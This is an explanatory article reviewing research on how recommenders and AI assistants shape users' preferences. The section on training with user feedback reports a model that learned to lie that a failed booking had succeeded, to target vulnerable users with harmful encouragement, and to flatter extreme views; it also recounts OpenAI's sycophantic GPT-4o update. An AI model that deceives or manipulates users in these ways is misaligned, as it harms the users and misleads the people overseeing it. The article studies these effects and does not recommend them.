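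These experiments measured only short-term effects, and a brief visit to an unfamiliar site can't show what years of recommendations do. Political opinions are also a demanding test of a recommender's influence, partly because people hear about politics from many other sources. A recommender could have more influence on a person's taste in music or recipes, where preferences are weaker and the app may be their main source, but the experiments did not test this.

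### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Most of these experiments measure how users respond to a system. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, also studied how the system responded to users. They worked with one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

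The platform normally scores every video for each user and shows the 10 to 20 with the highest scores. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the scores of the reminder videos for a randomly chosen group of users, and stopped once a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others without the boost, and tracked both groups for another eight weeks. During the campaign, 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

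The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the other group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use fell to about 1% and disappeared after the sixth week, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the platform had removed the boost. There was no effect on live broadcasts, which lie outside the system that recommends short videos, or on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

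To find out whether the feed or the users had changed, Luo and colleagues used the identity

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched

These two parts correspond to items shown and clicks per item in the two-topic example, and both changed. The share of recommendations going to games, for example, rose by about 3.9% of its previous level and kept that gain for the following eight weeks, while the share going to books fell by about 2.4%. Categories gained more if people who liked celebrity videos also tended to watch them. People also watched a larger share of the videos recommended to them in almost every category, but this increase did not follow the same pattern.

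Luo and colleagues attribute the result to missing data. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had no record that they enjoyed them, just as the app with two topics could not record a new interest in B. The campaign generated the missing data and the system adjusted. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same, and they watched more because more accurate data gave them a feed that suited them better.

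The evidence for this account is suggestive but not strong. If it were right, the system should have learned most from the campaign about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Celebrity content did increase most in the feeds of the two groups of such users, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but these increases were not statistically different from those of other users. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations also rose by only 0.6% over the eight weeks after the campaign, much less than the share for games. Alternatively, people who stay up later may watch more of whatever is popular at 3 a.m., and the system would then recommend more of it. Luo and colleagues also cannot fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform, although that should probably have increased the viewing of live broadcasts too.

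The data would look much the same if the campaign had given some people a new late-night habit or a new liking for games. The two groups kept getting different recommendations, so their later behaviour reflects their feeds as well as any change in the users themselves. The platform could have separated the two effects by giving both groups the same feed for a while and checking whether they still watched different things. It would also have had to ask users how they felt about the extra viewing, since Luo and colleagues measured only behaviour and some of the people watching at 3 a.m. might have agreed with the celebrities.

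## Auto-induced distributional shift: how a learning system changes its own data

After the sleep reminders, the video platform's system was learning from late-night viewing that its own recommendations had helped to cause. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this auto-induced distributional shift, or ADS, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a learning system receives, and it is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. For example, a program trained on summer data to predict car crashes may do badly once the roads ice over. That is distributional shift but not ADS, because the program did not cause the ice.

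A recommender can cause auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) by changing its audience. For example, a news site full of inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones, even if no reader's views change. A recommender can also change the interests of the people who stay. If an assistant keeps suggesting high-protein meals, pasta lovers may stop using it, and the remaining users may come to like lentils. The company would see growing interest in protein from either change.

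Either change can make a system look more accurate. Suppose an app predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 60% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If the less predictable half leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, although the app is no better at predicting anyone. Krueger and colleagues regard this as a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

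ADS can also be desirable. A collision alarm works well when its warning makes the driver brake and the predicted crash never happens. Krueger and colleagues separate good cases from bad ones by asking whether the change serves the purpose of the system. That question is easy to answer for collision alarms, because everyone wants fewer crashes, but harder for a cooking assistant that teaches someone to like lentils, because people may disagree about whether changing tastes is part of its purpose.

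It can also be hard to tell whether a change is auto-induced. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines how users' prompts to language models drift after a model's release and treats this drift as natural, though some of it may be a response to the models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reviews evidence that people rewrite their prompts to get better answers, become less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, and carry habits from early conversations into later ones.

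### Incentives that a system may or may not follow

Krueger and colleagues say a system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would raise its measured performance. This does not imply that the system wants or plans to change them. The researchers use four terms to describe how an incentive relates to what a system does.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its performance. In the example above, the app has an incentive to drive away its less predictable users. The incentive is hidden if the learning method would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that learns only from whether someone clicked the latest item gets no signal about who comes back tomorrow. The incentive is revealed if the method would learn the behaviour, and the system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves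 that way.

A system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the system is too small, has trained too little or has easier ways to improve. Good behaviour so far therefore does not show that an incentive is hidden, and a small change to the training method could lead the system to pursue it. When an incentive is hidden, a system can still change users' preferences by accident. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, since people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

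### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues designed two problems to test which learning methods reveal incentives for ADS. The problems are simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could detect. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on a piece of code.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, A and B, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, A doesn't vary in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes A's variance from the next round's loss. If that variance is larger than 0.25, the guess lowers the total expected loss over time, but only through its effect on the next round.

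In the other test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 each round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its future conditions. A recommender would do something similar if it showed a slightly less appealing video today to make the viewer easier to please next month.

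Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common technique for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and, after a set number of rounds, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's settings. Each learner still learned only from its current round, and the scoring rule was unchanged. But a learner that happened to cooperate, or to guess high for B, could score better when the algorithm compared learners, and the algorithm would then copy it. Learners often failed when populations were large, especially when comparisons were frequent.

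Failures occurred even when the algorithm compared learners after every round, which leaves no time for cooperation to benefit the learner later. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the comparison also reflects a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is benefiting from that earlier move. To test this, they used Q-learning on a single learner, without a population. Q-learning tracks the average reward for each move and usually chooses the move with the higher average. Because the learner mostly repeats itself, its data mostly consist of cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. The averages can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection.

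In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of defecting with a bad result and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner can go wrong by confusing the effect of a move with the conditions its past moves created, but it gives no reason to think this is common.

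The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage over its competitors. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms, although learners in small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

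Companies often do something similar to population-based training by hand. They run several versions of a recommender, compare the results after a few weeks and keep the best one. Each version may learn only from the next click, but the comparison could favour a version that made its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and the effect might be small compared with ordinary differences in quality between versions.

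### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something that matches their interests. Readers of that type then become more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in its topic also rises relative to other topics, whether or not they liked the article.

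The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. With it, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience also changed faster, typically narrowing to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Among learners of similar accuracy, however, population-based training was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If this holds for real systems, tests on a weak model could miss a problem that appears once the model improves.

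Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts with population-based training, and it mostly hampered learning without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this problem because the simulated sites diverge, so the best recommendation on one may be wrong on the next.

The simulated readers' interests changed because the researchers wrote a rule that exposure always raises interest. They base the rule on the illusory truth effect, but that effect concerns whether people believe a claim, and the evidence on liking suggests that boredom eventually sets in. The results also depend on the audience changing faster than individual interests do. The simulation therefore shows that training that selects among learners can increase a shift already under way, but it can't be used to estimate how far real readers' interests would move.

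### Retraining until the predictions come true

Even without selection among learners, a system can settle on preferences it helped to create because engineers keep retraining it on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

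Suppose that an assistant suggests high-protein dinners more often the higher it predicts its users' taste for them, and that the average taste, on some scale, is

taste = 1 + 0.5 × prediction

Without any influence from the assistant, average taste would be 1. The company measures this and sets the prediction to 1, which raises taste to 1.5. It retrains the system on the new data and predicts 1.5, and taste rises to 1.75. The next values are 1.875 and 1.94, and they keep approaching 2. If the prediction were 2, taste would also be 2, so retraining would change nothing.

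At this point the predictions are steady, their errors average zero, and every comparison with users' current behaviour would confirm them. Yet half of the measured taste exists only because of the system. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, which means it is the best model for the data it produces. A company could still discover the original value if it had kept its earliest data or had some users who never received the suggestions, but collecting more of the same data would not help.

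If taste without the system is μ and each point of prediction adds ε points of taste, the process settles at μ/(1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that point by ε, so when ε is small the process quickly settles near μ. With an ε of 0.9 it would settle at 10μ, and with an ε of 1 or more it would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires that people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and that the measure of error has a suitable shape.

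Retraining can also cycle between predictions. Suppose people avoid a road when an app predicts that it will be busy and crowd onto it when the app predicts that it will be clear. Each prediction then makes the opposite one correct, so the app switches its prediction each time it is retrained. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

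Some kinds of influence don't change where retraining ends up. In the joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, a prediction one point too high raised ratings by only about 0.35 points. At that rate, someone who would otherwise give a joke 3 would give it about 3.35 after seeing a prediction of 4. If the system learned from this and predicted 3.35, they would give it about 3.12, then 3.04, and the ratings would return to 3. This happens because an accurate prediction has no effect on the rating, whereas in the dinner example every increase in the prediction leads to more exposure and more liking. The result of retraining a real system therefore depends on which kind of influence it has, and suggestions that people repeatedly act on seem closer to the dinner example.

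The retraining described so far does not reward the system for changing anyone. But Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is usually not the one with the lowest error. To adapt their example of a biased coin, suppose a user accepts a protein plan 60% of the time when the assistant forecasts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the acceptance rate by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is about 63.3%, which exactly matches the resulting acceptance rate. If the assistant instead forecasts 70%, the user accepts 65% of the time. The forecast is now five points too high, but its average squared error falls slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230, because the user's choices have become more predictable.

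In Krueger and colleagues' terms, there is an incentive to push the user further, but ordinary retraining hides it. A company would reveal it by trying several forecasts and keeping the one with the lowest error after release. The gain in this example is tiny, however. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the stable and lowest-error models are close together when predictions have little influence on people.

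*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) generalizes earlier work on stability. It proves that algorithms which learn continuously, and do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model, reach a form of stability no matter how people respond to their predictions. This rules out one kind of runaway loop. But a system can settle down even if it strongly influences its users, so we can infer little from its stability about what they liked before.

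Similar questions arise when companies train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, describes a result showing that retraining stabilizes if the share of generated text stays small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects its results on language models to this research and to concerns about "model collapse", in which models degrade after repeated training on generated text.

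### When the person who judges the result has changed

A company might reasonably reply that its users now like protein at level 2, so the system gives them what they want. Error rates can't settle whether that is good enough, because the people judging the result have changed somewhat since they started. Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice and her soothing diet assistant, built a model for this problem. A Markov decision process, the usual model of a system that makes a series of decisions, has a fixed rule for how much reward each action earns. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state, which the system's actions can change.

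Their main example is Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob would rate the first piece of conspiracy content at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further piece at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total after H steps of conspiracy content is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

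This is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. So a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans at least three steps ahead does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have this kind of objective, because they count each click from the viewpoint of the user at that moment.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would make the system leave him alone only if he started without an interest in conspiracies. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him such content. If he later lost interest for some unrelated reason, its best strategy would be to draw him back in, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time would not necessarily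 help, since someone who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

Relying on initial preferences can even push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to write poetry, then keep him at it while he was miserable.

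Bob's case feels easy because most people think becoming a conspiracy theorist is bad. Suppose instead that he dislikes opera at first and comes to love it after one performance, with the same ratings of −100 and +100. Many people would then be glad the system took him to the opera. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone which influence is legitimate.

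Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such systems, and each could go wrong in at least one of their examples. These five show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
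| The person's at the start | Bob can be stuck with his initial views, and Derek can end up miserable |
| What the person's would have been without the system | The system can't help people to improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Every possible version of the person's | For Bob, the system can only do nothing |

The fourth approach resembles an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues to compare a recommender's effects with "safe shifts", such as the changes people would go through without the recommender.

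Limiting how far ahead a system plans is another partial remedy. Krueger and colleagues favoured it because a system that ignores the future gains nothing from changing it. But clickbait earns a click now and loses trust later, so a short-sighted recommender will choose it even when a far-sighted one might not. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. Carroll and colleagues invented the rewards in all of their examples and used no data from people, so the examples show that the objectives can fail but not how often they would, or how easily a real person like Bob would change his mind.

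### Training language models on users' reactions

Bob's problem may arise in language models because companies often train them on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These people are usually paid raters, and the model has no information about them. If ordinary users supply the feedback, the person who receives an answer also grades it, and the model may have information about that person from a whole conversation or a stored profile.

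Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users simulated by language models and received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for its answers. The researchers retrained it on this feedback and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

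| What the simulated user wanted | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| To book a ticket, when the booking tool had failed | No mention of an error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
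| To discuss a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the conversations about temptation, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change in this case, presumably because the tests did not resemble the few conversations in which it gave harmful encouragement.

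Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task it led the trained model to stop lying and discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

These results all come from simulated users, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a few people who reward bad answers could be enough to teach a model to give them. That is plausible for temptation and politics, where the model exploited wishes that users already had. But those results are not evidence that preferences changed, since each of those conversations was a single exchange. Only the advice on harmful actions resembles the case of Bob, where changing what a person does leads to better ratings later,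 and the researchers call that set-up unrealistic. When they tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, the process became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

A similar problem has occurred in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was so sycophantic (eager to please and agree with users) that OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

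Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. Selecting a model partly because users liked it may have rewarded the same flattery that the ratings did. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

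This is observed evidence that a company's use of feedback can go wrong on a large scale. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. The episode is also evidence for only half of the loop, from users to the model. The update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI's account does not show whether it changed what any user believed or liked.

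*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people reward agreement in three large collections of human comparisons of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. These weak signals count against the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter.

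However, the averages hide some worrying cases. For mistaken moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings from people in five countries to study differences in values. Even a small bias in the ratings might matter after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model already gives.

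Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar but modest effect when AI judges replaced human raters. They trained one small model with instructions that emphasised values chosen because they seemed likely to reward flattery, such as supportiveness, and another with instructions that played those values down. The first model agreed inappropriately 3 points more often. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

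Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to flag real conversations with the assistant Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, or to leave moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set that users had rated, flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

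This evidence is observed but correlational. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and some may truly want to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues also found users who later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written, so a thumbs-up did not always mean lasting approval. Training on such ratings without correction would make these conversations more common. It might also change who uses the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trust sycophantic models more and may be drawn to use them more, and their ratings would then make up a larger share of the data.

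A model can adapt to a user in this way without retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This was again a simulation, with invented users and fixed questions.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that goes further by adapting a model to each user's feedback. It combines a person's corrections and other reactions from many conversations into a single adjustment, which it adds to the model's internal activity whenever that person asks something. Because any one reaction is noisy, the method looks for a stable preference across many. That should filter out passing moods, but the taste in the dinner example was also stable once it settled at 2. If the model's earlier answers helped shape the person's reactions, the adjustment would include that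 influence, and the next answers would strengthen it.

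## What AI assistants do to users' preferences

OpenAI's withdrawn update is evidence that users' ratings can change a model. Experiments on people who talk to AI assistants or write with them examine how the assistants change users. Most of these experiments measure opinions, but one recent set of studies measures a preference directly by asking people whom they would rather confide in, both before and after they try one of the options.

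### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Finally, people chose between an AI and a human stranger for the next time they had such an experience.

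| Whom people talked to | People | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The final choices differed by nearly 25 percentage points, and the effect held both for people who had first wanted the AI and for people who had first wanted a human. The human group moved about 17 points towards humans, while the AI group's choices hardly moved after five minutes with an AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who tried a human listener and liked it better than they had expected.

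This before-and-after comparison is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the last one "a human stranger", who may sound less inviting. About 5 points of the 25-point gap between the groups existed before anyone had chatted. The groups may have differed slightly because the software moved people to the AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes, and the researchers excluded more people from the human group for technical problems and very short conversations. The remaining gap of about 20 points is still large for a five-minute chat. Shi and colleagues asked for the final choice immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show how long the gap lasted.

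### Learning from experience or growing familiar

Five minutes could change such a choice in at least two ways. People may have tried an option, learned what it was like and revised their view of it. Or the option may have become more attractive simply because they had encountered it, as in the mere-exposure effect. The difference matters because a bad experience should lower a preference based on learning, whereas familiarity could make people like almost any tolerable option more if a system showed it to them.

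The beliefs Shi and colleagues measured suggest that people were learning about the AI. Before the chat, people chose between a human and an AI mostly by which they expected to be more supportive and less judgmental. After talking to the AI, they rated it 1.07 points higher on emotional support than they had expected, on a seven-point scale, and 0.52 points higher on being non-judgmental. People who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI's support about as highly as people who had wanted an AI did at the start.

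Talking to a human had more mixed effects on people's beliefs. People found human listeners much less judgmental than they had feared, by 1.23 points, but no more supportive than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human rated the support they received 0.69 points below their expectations. If people simply came to like whatever they had just encountered, all of these ratings would probably have improved.

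Still, the liking may have caused the beliefs. Someone who enjoys a conversation is likely to rate the other party generously on everything, and a rise in belief alongside a change in choice doesn't show that the belief caused the choice. People also rated the AI above human listeners on empathy and enjoyment only if they had chosen to talk to the AI, even though a language model scored its replies as equally empathetic whether or not they had chosen it.

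People can learn something true from an experience and still overgeneralize from it. The AI wrote about 57 words per turn and the human listeners about 15, so participants may have correctly learned that an AI gives fuller replies than a stranger typing quickly for $3.40. But that is little evidence of how an AI compares with a close friend or a therapist.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI that went beyond strangers and single chats. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. At the start and end of the study, people said whom they would turn to when they wanted to vent or talk about personal issues. They could choose both a chatbot and a human, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

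| Assigned conversations | Ticked AI, start and end | Ticked a human, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

All three groups became more familiar with ChatGPT, but the group that never had a reason to confide in it showed no increase, so familiarity with the product can't explain the shift. Getting used to confiding in a chatbot still could, since only the other two groups did much of that.

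Among participants who could talk about anything, a language model classified only 9.6% of conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet their preference for AI rose almost as much. This could be because a few conversations are enough to find out what confiding in an AI is like, but it also fits the exposure research, in which the first few encounters have most of the effect.

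The fall in how often people ticked humans is harder to explain as learning. Someone who discovers that ChatGPT is a good listener has a reason to tick it as well, but no obvious reason to stop ticking humans. Perhaps people ticked only the option that now appealed to them most. Only the personal group's fall was significantly larger than the non-personal group's.

The study has some weaknesses. More than 2,500 people enrolled, but only 981 remained in the analysis, mostly because the rest had missed surveys or daily tasks. The three groups started from quite different points, although the analysis adjusted for this. There was no group without AI. The researchers recorded what people said they would do, so the study doesn't show whether they actually called their friends less often.

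Shi and colleagues also found that the more often the AI validated a user's feelings, the more likely that user was to prefer AI at the end, even after adjusting for their starting preference and assigned topic. But people who are already warming to a chatbot tend to tell it more, which gives it more feelings to validate.

### Weeks of advice from personalised and agreeable assistants

Personalisation might strengthen these effects, since a system that has information about a user can fit its suggestions to them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

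With every version, people felt closer to the AI each day, found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close they felt to it, how readily they accepted impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or how comfortable they felt asking a chatbot for advice. People did notice the personalisation, rating both personalised versions as clearly more tailored to them. At first, it made them less inclined to take the AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI presumptuous if it seems to know them before they have got to know it.

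People felt closer each day even to the version that started afresh daily and knew nothing about them, so the growing closeness can't have come from the AI learning about them. Either they learned how to get more out of it or they got used to it. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change, which suggests that they were not simply becoming fonder of it in every respect. But the topic also changed each day, and no group went without AI, so some of the trend may have come from the topics or from taking part in a study.

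People who used the memory version or the version without personalisation also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those who used the questionnaire version did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI which recites a profile feels more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they did not test this.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either used no AI for three weeks or had 12 conversations over that time about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Users generally preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable version than with the neutral one,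 a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). The effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so most of it did not need weeks of repetition.

Participants' rating of how well the AI understood them was the only rating that rose over the sessions, and it rose with both the agreeable and the neutral versions. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so the AI could not have come to understand anyone better. To the extent that people preferred the AI because it seemed to understand them, their preference rested partly on an inaccurate impression of it.

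Users of the agreeable version also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But they spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because agreement would matter most there, so everyday requests would probably produce smaller differences.

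In another of their experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Because they had tried the alternatives, their preference is closer to an informed choice of the more pleasant conversation than to one manufactured by repetition.

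### Suggestions that finish the user's sentences

Writing assistants influence people less noticeably than chatbots do, by suggesting the next few words. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's view, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

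In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger pair of experiments in *Science Advances*, covering issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports 2,582 participants in total. They wrote a short essay with or without an assistant whose suggested endings leaned one way, then rated their own position from 1 to 5. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who used the biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position than those who did not. This included people who read its suggestions but accepted none. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant described its suggestions as reasonable and balanced.

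Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the shift in people's opinions persisted despite a warning about the bias before they wrote and a debriefing afterward, and that it appeared across political leanings. The suggestions also changed opinions more than a prewritten list of arguments did. If good reasons alone had changed people's minds, reading the list should have worked about as well, so encountering a view while composing one's own answer seems to matter.

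In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an opinionated AI assistant influences people's writing. The assistant, which favoured or criticised social media, suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers interviewed 19 people straight after writing, while replaying the session to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers typically had not finished working out what they thought when the first suggestion appeared. They then spent their effort judging the suggestions and expanding on the ones that seemed right, and did less of the remembering and inventing that writing usually begins with. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted word for word.

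The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They could reject any suggestion, but that didn't help them notice the ideas they would have had without it. Similarly, the meal planner's high-protein plan arrives on Sunday evening before the user has thought about dinner. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI. However, the assistant in these experiments was more opinionated than most commercial products, and the researchers asked for opinions soon after the writing, when any influence would be strongest.

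*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations with a language model changed people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. In a control group that had no such conversation, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94, so people were not just answering at random. With two of the three sets of instructions, the model moved people who had disagreed with it more than it moved others.

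The information an AI gives may affect users' attitudes more than a flattering tone does. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people used an AI search tool to read about ranked-choice voting, which many of them hardly knew. Slanted information strongly affected their attitudes, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before, which matches the finding from exposure research that weak or new preferences are the easiest to change.

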